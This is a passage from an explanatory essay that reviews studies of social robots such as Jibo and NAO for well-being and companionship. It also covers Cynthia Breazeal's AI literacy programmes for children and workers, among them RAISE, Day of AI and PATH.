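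No group of students did the exercises without Jibo, so the study cannot show how much the robot contributed. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that exercises of this kind improve well-being when people deliver them. The seven students who withdrew may also have been those who benefited least. This before-and-after design is common in the field. *Use of Social Robots in Mental Health and Well-Being Research*, a systematic review, lists several other examples. In one, 71 nursing-home residents with dementia spent 15 minutes with the robotic seal Paro when they were upset, and their mood improved.

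The group's next Jibo study had a much better design. In *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023), 70 people lived with one of three versions of the robot for eight weeks. One version was only an assistant, another also taught well-being exercises as a coach would, and the third gave the same exercises in the supportive manner of a peer. According to the abstract, this companion version was the most effective at building an alliance with people. *Designing and deploying robotic companions to improve human psychological wellbeing*, an MIT thesis on the project, adds that the companion version led to better well-being, more readiness to change and less negative emotion. It also reports that the robots went to 80 homes across the United States during the pandemic, so the published comparison probably leaves out about ten households.

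This is the best evidence for what Breazeal calls relational AI. The coach and the companion had the same body and taught the same exercises, so the difference in alliance most likely came from the companion's manner. Turkle could accept the result and still find it alarming, because it means designers can strengthen a bond just by making the machine talk like a friend. The psychological risk may also be higher with a companion than with a coach. *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* argues that coaching is less demanding than companionship, since a coach and client have a goal outside the relationship.

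People don't seem to prefer such robots to humans when they can compare the two. *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (2024) summarises a five-week study of a human coach and a robot coach that a person operated remotely. Participants liked both, but rated the human more likeable and more intelligent. This is mildly reassuring, given Turkle's fear that people will come to think robots are better company. The finding is less relevant to people who can't get a human coach, who are the people Breazeal has in mind.

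### Physical presence and humanlike form

Breazeal claims that a robot's physical presence engages people emotionally more than a screen does. In the Autom trial, people used the robot longer than the computer, but the computer had no voice or eyes. The difference might have come mainly from the robot's speech or gaze rather than its body. A fair test would compare the robot with a screen character that talks and behaves the same way.

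Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026), who are independent of Breazeal, came closer to this in *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question distressing thoughts and change unhelpful habits, but many people who take it online without a therapist give up. The researchers randomly assigned 39 students to three short sessions with a text website, the same website with an on-screen character, or a small humanoid robot called NAO, which they kept motionless because the on-screen character couldn't move either. The students then rated from 1 to 6 how far they had done the exercises between sessions. For a breathing exercise, the averages were 5.1 with the robot, 3.1 with the character and 1.8 with text. Students also felt more involved with the robot.

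These differences are large, but the students with the robot had to travel to it, while the others could take part from anywhere. People who have made a trip for a session may take the exercises more seriously. Konijn and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another experiment in which all 22 students came to the laboratory. Twelve had the robot and ten had a laptop that showed a picture of it. This time, the students with the robot did not think about the sessions or follow their suggestions significantly more often than those with the laptop. Everyone with the robot finished all three sessions, while two of the ten with the laptop dropped out, so the difference in sessions completed was barely statistically significant. The experiment had about half the participants the researchers had calculated they needed, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even so, the trip may explain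 much of the robot's advantage in the earlier experiment.

The broader literature supports Breazeal. A review by Li of 38 studies, cited by Konijn and colleagues, concluded that people respond more positively and more socially to a physical robot than to a virtual character. A body therefore probably increases engagement, at least at first. It is much less certain whether it also makes treatment or teaching work better.

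Breazeal says that, in her experience, a more humanlike design has never improved outcomes. This claim is harder to check because few of these studies varied the robot's form. *VITA* (2023) describes one that did, in which employees of a technology company did well-being exercises with one of two differently shaped robots over four weeks. The shape may have affected how they perceived the coach, which is different from how much the coaching helped. There is also some evidence against her claim. In their paper on the talking doll, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues cite earlier research in which more humanlike agents were more persuasive, where "humanlike" covered physical and social presence as well as appearance. A more persuasive robot might be a better coach, but it might also be better at selling things to children, so Breazeal has a good reason to avoid humanlike designs even if her claim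 about outcomes is wrong.

### Loneliness and human company

Most of the research on robots and loneliness involves older people. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, a study of older adults who talked with a robot over six weeks, cites a meta-analysis in which robots significantly reduced depression and loneliness among residents of long-term care. It also cites a four-week trial in Japan in which a small robot called BOCCO emo reduced loneliness among older people living alone.

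Results from longer studies are weaker. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, followed 19 people in independent and assisted living who had a robotic pet for six months. Their depression and loneliness did not fall, but both were low to begin with, so there was little room for improvement. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports on five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. They enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of them wanted to keep it, but their scores on psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Neither study had a comparison group, so researchers can't know whether the women would have declined faster without the robot, which is a real possibility at their age.

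A robot probably helps people who have very little company the most, which fits Breazeal's argument from the shortage of carers. This doesn't settle whether robots bring people together, because loneliness scores could fall either because the robot got residents talking to each other or because it replaced human company.

### From scripts to open conversation

Nearly all the robots in these experiments could say only a narrow range of things. Autom assembled its remarks from scripts, Jibo used fixed rules to interpret students' replies, and Tega could not answer all of a child's questions. Robots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can talk about almost anything. VITA uses such a model for a robot coach that adapts to the person over repeated sessions.

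Children saw the robot Tega as more human when a person was operating it, even though its body was the same. A language model may have a similar effect because it also makes a robot more responsive. If so, the finding that children place robots midway between people and things may not last. A robot that doesn't run out of conversation could also keep people interested for longer than a scripted one, which would increase both the benefits of a good coach and the attachment that worries Turkle.

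Using a language model also gives designers less control. Jibo's makers could decide in advance what it would say about religion, but nobody can review everything a language model might say to a lonely person over several months. Earlier studies of robot coaches had not looked at whether what the robot said was appropriate, according to a 2024 study of a robot workplace coach's language. This was a small omission with scripted robots, because a person had written or approved each line before any participant heard it.

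The doll experiment is probably the least reliable guide to newer toys. Some children treated Cayla as a younger child who didn't know the rules, which may be why they didn't obey it. A toy that can explain itself and answer objections is unlikely to give that impression. Williams and colleagues expected an agent to have more influence if it looked or sounded like an adult, and to gain influence as a child spent more time with it.

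## Teaching children to understand and control AI

Breazeal sees education as one way to keep people from trusting machines too much. In 2021 she founded RAISE (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment and Education) with two MIT colleagues, Hal Abelson and Eric Klopfer. RAISE promotes AI literacy, which means understanding AI systems well enough to use, question and build them. This includes knowing what they are, how they work, where they fail and how they affect people.

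### Breazeal's argument

She gave her reasons in the June 2025 interview with Pioneers of AI, saying that children already use AI and that it is shaping them. When RAISE began, AI was part of social media, early deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, audio or video made with AI) were appearing, and many people had no idea how many of the products they used relied on AI.

Listeners assume that someone who talks well about a subject knows much more about it, and they are usually right. That assumption can fail with AI, which Breazeal says only "sort of" mimics human intelligence. A system can produce a good answer without deeply understanding it, because the reader supplies the meaning. People who don't realise this rely on AI for things it does badly, and may give up their own authority to it. "We gotta be calling the shots as human beings," she said, according to the Masters of Scale transcript.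 She concludes that teaching about AI should start in childhood, and that children should make things with AI as well as use it.

Some evidence supports the early steps. For *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (2022), Williams, Ali and colleagues surveyed American pupils of about 12 in the summer of 2020, before teaching them about AI. All 45 who answered the question had used YouTube, which uses AI to recommend videos. Only six of 35 said they were smarter than AI, and more than half thought that wireless printers used AI. So these children already readily credited machines with intelligence two years before ChatGPT. The last step is the weakest because it assumes that children who understand AI will trust it more sensibly.

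### Whether human control depends on what AI can do

In the same interview, Breazeal said she would not ascribe "true reasoning" to these systems "at all yet". Less than a year later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). It is hard to think of a useful definition of "reasoning" that excludes this. Her statement is out of date, although she allowed for that by saying "yet".

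Her case for human control depends only partly on the statement. One of her reasons for keeping people in charge is that they overestimate AI, and this reason weakens as AI improves. Someone who defers to a system that is right more often than they are may be acting sensibly. But skill at proofs doesn't determine what a system should be used for or whose interests it serves. A chatbot that reasons very well might also be very good at keeping a lonely teenager talking, which makes control more important. Her warning against inferring one ability from another also still holds, since a proof in geometry is poor evidence that the same model gives safe medical advice.

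But the teaching has to change. A lesson that lists reasoning among the things AI can't do would now mislead children. They need to learn how to check what a particular system does well, because any fixed list will soon be wrong.

### RAISE and Day of AI

RAISE reaches schools largely through Day of AI, a programme it launched with Ethan Berman, president of i2 Learning. Day of AI gives teachers free lessons, assessments and training, and has resources for families. In August 2026 it released what it calls the first free AI literacy curriculum in the United States with lessons for every grade from preschool through high school. MIT News' *School districts, slowly, build guidance around AI learning in classrooms* quotes Day of AI's executive director, Jeffrey Riley, as saying that children should become "healthy skeptics" who "mistrust and verify" what AI tells them.

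The ports company DP World has given RAISE significant funding. It also appears among Day of AI's partners and supporters, along with the i.am.angel Foundation, a charity founded by the musician will.i.am.

Breazeal calls the central idea of the lessons "computational action", which means that children use computing to make things that matter in their own lives before they become experts. In 2020, for example, several pupils built programs that identified face masks and ranked them by how well they protected against COVID-19. One reason for this approach is that Breazeal finds many children today scared about their future, whereas she was uncertain about hers when growing up but not scared. She thinks that making something useful gives them hope and motivates them to learn, because "they don't have to wait for the adults to do it".

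This approach comes from Seymour Papert, an MIT pioneer of educational computing, who argued that people learn well by building things. Designers in this tradition want tools with a low floor, a high ceiling and wide walls. A low floor means beginners can start easily. RAISE's tools often let children program by snapping blocks together on a screen, as in Scratch, a children's programming language from the MIT Media Lab. A high ceiling leaves room for ambitious work, such as building a working phone app with AI in App Inventor, one of RAISE's tools. Wide walls allow many kinds of project, so a child who likes dancing can train a program to recognise dance moves. Breazeal connects wide walls with including more children.

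One of the 2020 courses used a small $40 robot, and teachers expected to drop the robot part because their schools couldn't afford it.

### A lesson on biased data

One of the 2020 lessons teaches pupils how a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, can go wrong because of the examples it learns from. People give the program labelled examples, and it labels new things by how closely they resemble those examples. The teacher starts with a classifier trained only on large white marshmallows, and discusses how well it would classify small pink ones.

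Pupils then consider a program that recognises red apples but not yellow or green ones. All 18 who answered worked out that its training examples must have been red. Twelve of 17 could say how to fix it, for instance by adding apples of other colours. Four said only that it needed more data, which wouldn't help if the new apples were also red.

The next program labels men as doctors and women as nurses. Seventeen of 18 pupils blamed a lack of female doctors or male nurses in the data. Asked why this might harm society, six called the program sexist. Two went further and connected it with bias that could lead to unfair treatment even if users didn't see it.

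In the last example, a worker at a sweet factory labels M&Ms "yummy" or "not yummy" and prefers green ones. The factory then introduces a pink M&M. Nine of 14 pupils correctly predicted that the program would probably reject it. Three thought it wouldn't have enough information to decide, but a classifier like this still picks one of its categories unless someone has trained it to do otherwise. This is a concrete example of Breazeal's warning about fluent answers, since a program may give a definite answer only because it has no option to answer "don't know".

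Pupils on another course trained their own classifiers. One made a program to judge whether a food was safe for dogs, using 27 examples of safe foods but only 14 of unsafe ones. The researchers identified this imbalance when they marked the project. The program tended to call foods safe, presumably because a new food had more safe examples to resemble. Calling an unsafe food safe is the more dangerous mistake for a dog. The remedy is to add unsafe foods until the two groups are about equal, then test the program on foods it hasn't seen.

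Pupils on that course found planning a test hardest. Many also didn't plan how users' feedback would improve their projects. One pupil designed a robot maths tutor and wanted to ask children how much they liked it, but didn't think to check whether their maths improved. Professional studies of social robots sometimes have a similar gap.

### What pupils learned

Day of AI reports on its website that it has reached more than five million students and that 93% of teachers rate its materials "good" or "excellent". These figures measure reach and teacher satisfaction, but not how much students learned.

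The evidence on learning comes from much smaller groups. In the 2020 study, 11 teachers helped researchers teach 78 pupils from eight states in week-long online workshops. Some pupils learned about generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one program makes fake images and another tries to detect them. Of the 17 who answered a question about how this works, 41% got it right before the workshop and 71% did afterwards.

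A lesson on deepfakes was less successful. Pupils took a quiz on identifying fakes, learned some ways to spot them, and took the same quiz again. Their average score barely changed, going from 53.44 to 53.55. Today's fakes are more convincing than those of 2020, so teaching children to look for visual flaws is probably even less useful now. Riley's advice to verify information is better, if it means checking where a picture came from.

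Williams and colleagues note that teachers picked the pupils, who may have been unusually keen, and that nobody had validated the tests. There was also no comparison group. In *Developing Middle School Students' AI Literacy*, Lee, Ali and colleagues (2021) reported significant gains in pupils' understanding of AI and its potential biases after another online workshop. Breazeal co-authored both studies. Together they make it fairly likely that a short course can teach motivated 12-year-olds some facts about AI, but they don't show how long the knowledge lasts or whether it changes what children do at home.

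*How does my robot know who I am?* (DiPaola, 2021), a master's thesis that Breazeal supervised, came closer to testing behaviour. DiPaola studied 75 fourth and fifth graders, almost all of whom had their own Jibo at home for two months. One group had no lessons, and a second learned to program Jibo. A third learned how social robots work and how they affect society, including the risks of bias and loss of privacy, and a fourth did some of both. The classes ran 90 minutes a week for six weeks.

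DiPaola expected children who programmed Jibo to feel less close to it. To measure closeness, she showed the children seven pairs of circles, from completely separate to almost overlapping, and asked which pair best represented them and Jibo. The average was 4.1 out of 7 in the first week and 4.4 at the end, with no significant difference between the groups. The lessons didn't affect how much children used the robot either. After the first week they interacted with it about four times a day. All three groups that had lessons got better at saying what Jibo could and couldn't do, while the group without lessons did not.

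Children who had learned about robots' effects on society rated Jibo significantly less trustworthy than the other children did (p = 0.028). This was the only difference in how the children saw the robot. DiPaola had predicted it, which makes it more credible, but it comes from a single question among many comparisons, so it could be a chance result. The groups also weren't fully random, because children who couldn't or didn't want to attend the classes were put in the group without lessons.

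The thesis has mixed implications for Breazeal. It supports the earlier finding that showing children how the robot Cog worked hardly changed how alive it seemed to them, and unlike the earlier study, it had a comparison group. DiPaola concludes that education needs new approaches and that children will go on treating robots as social partners whatever they know about them, so AI literacy is a poor defence against attachment.

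Breazeal's main concern, however, is who has authority, and a child can be fond of a robot and still doubt what it says. If the result on trust is real, lessons can encourage that doubt. It is unclear whether the doubt would affect behaviour, since in the talking-doll study, how truthful children thought the doll was didn't predict whether they followed its lead. More doubt isn't always better, because a child can also be wrong to distrust a reliable system.

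### Who should make AI safe

The main objection to relying on AI literacy is that children shouldn't have to protect themselves from a manipulative chatbot when its maker could change it or the law could forbid it. The objection is reasonable, since nobody expects children to inspect the brakes on a school bus, and it fits Turkle's call to change the machines themselves. The results above strengthen the objection. If children can't learn to spot deepfakes from a lesson, and become attached to robots even when they know how the robots work, somebody else has to provide much of the protection.

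In July 2024 Breazeal and five colleagues, including DiPaola and Salazar-Gómez, published a policy brief on AI in American schools, from kindergarten through high school. *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12 Education* calls for federal action on AI literacy and four other areas: research, technical standards and auditing, help for schools in buying AI products, and guidance for educators. The recommendations are meant to leave states and school districts room to use AI in ways that meet their own needs.

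Under this plan, an auditor could test a reading tutor against a standard to see whether it is biased or leaks personal data, and a school district could refuse to buy it if it failed. Children wouldn't have to work this out themselves. Few districts could do such testing on their own, so the federal role makes sense. MIT Open Learning's *What you need to know about AI in the classroom* adds that families should be able to ask questions about the technology, and that a classroom tool is probably not very good if teachers and parents had no part in refining it. Breazeal also wants responsible design, particularly for technology that is socially persuasive and emotionally engaging, as Rawding reports in *What you need to know about living with AI*.

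This is a good answer for products that schools buy, but it does much less for the chatbot on a child's own phone or the talking toy in the bedroom. School districts don't choose those products, and children are most likely to become attached to them. Protecting children who use them would take rules that bind makers whoever the customer is. Even within schools, much of the official response so far has been advice. According to the Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All*, more than 30 states had issued guidance or policy frameworks on AI in schools by the end of 2025, but most dealt with implementation and ethics, and few with how AI affects children's development and learning.

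AI literacy could still help bring about stronger rules, because people who understand a technology are better able to say what they want from it. Day of AI has tried this by bringing students from all 50 states to the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston, where they drew up the STUDENT FIRST Act, a set of recommendations on AI in education that has no legal force. In October 2026, Day of AI announced a national tour to present students' views.

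If people are to control AI, they should also be able to refuse it, and children might decide that they don't want a product at all. Kiilerich (2026), in *AI is shaping kids. What if kids could shape AI, too?*, describes a teaching framework by Vanderbilt University researchers Golnaz Arastoopour Irgens and Sarah Burriss. They want pupils to ask who designed a tool, where its data came from and whether it serves their own goals, and then to consider whether to use it. Breazeal's lessons raise similar questions about data and design, but computational action starts from the assumption that children will build with AI.

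### From classrooms to jobs

In 2026 Breazeal's educational work expanded beyond schoolchildren. PATH (Pathways for AI Training and Hiring), which she leads, trains current workers and people looking for entry-level jobs, mainly through community colleges. MIT News' *PATH to boost AI training and career opportunities for industry-aligned jobs* (2026) announced PATH's expansion with Georgia State University in June. Employers help design the courses, and students work in person, in teams, on problems that companies bring. The first two regional hubs opened in Massachusetts and Georgia.

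In October, MIT announced MIT for America, an effort to improve education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from kindergarten to community college. Breazeal and Klopfer are faculty co-directors. Dizikes (2026) notes in *MIT announces the MIT for America initiative* that only 6% of American students enrol in computer science classes, and quotes Breazeal saying that education should let someone be "a fully engaged citizen or have the opportunity for economic mobility".

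The study of the 2020 workshops already gave a changing workforce as one reason to teach children about AI. But when Breazeal explains why RAISE began, she talks mostly about people who didn't know that the products they used contained AI. The main reason for PATH is that economic opportunity will increasingly depend on "practical, industry-relevant AI skill sets and mindsets". PATH emphasizes jobs partly because community-college students need work sooner than 12-year-olds do.

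The two aims can conflict. Employers have good reason to want workers who use AI well, but less reason to want workers who question whether the company should be using it. PATH includes responsible design and ethical awareness, which Breazeal says employers are looking for. Those parts of the course will be hardest to defend if employers care mainly about technical skill. More than 1,000 Georgia State students had enrolled in PATH courses by June. The programme's effect on economic mobility will depend on the jobs they get and how much those jobs pay.
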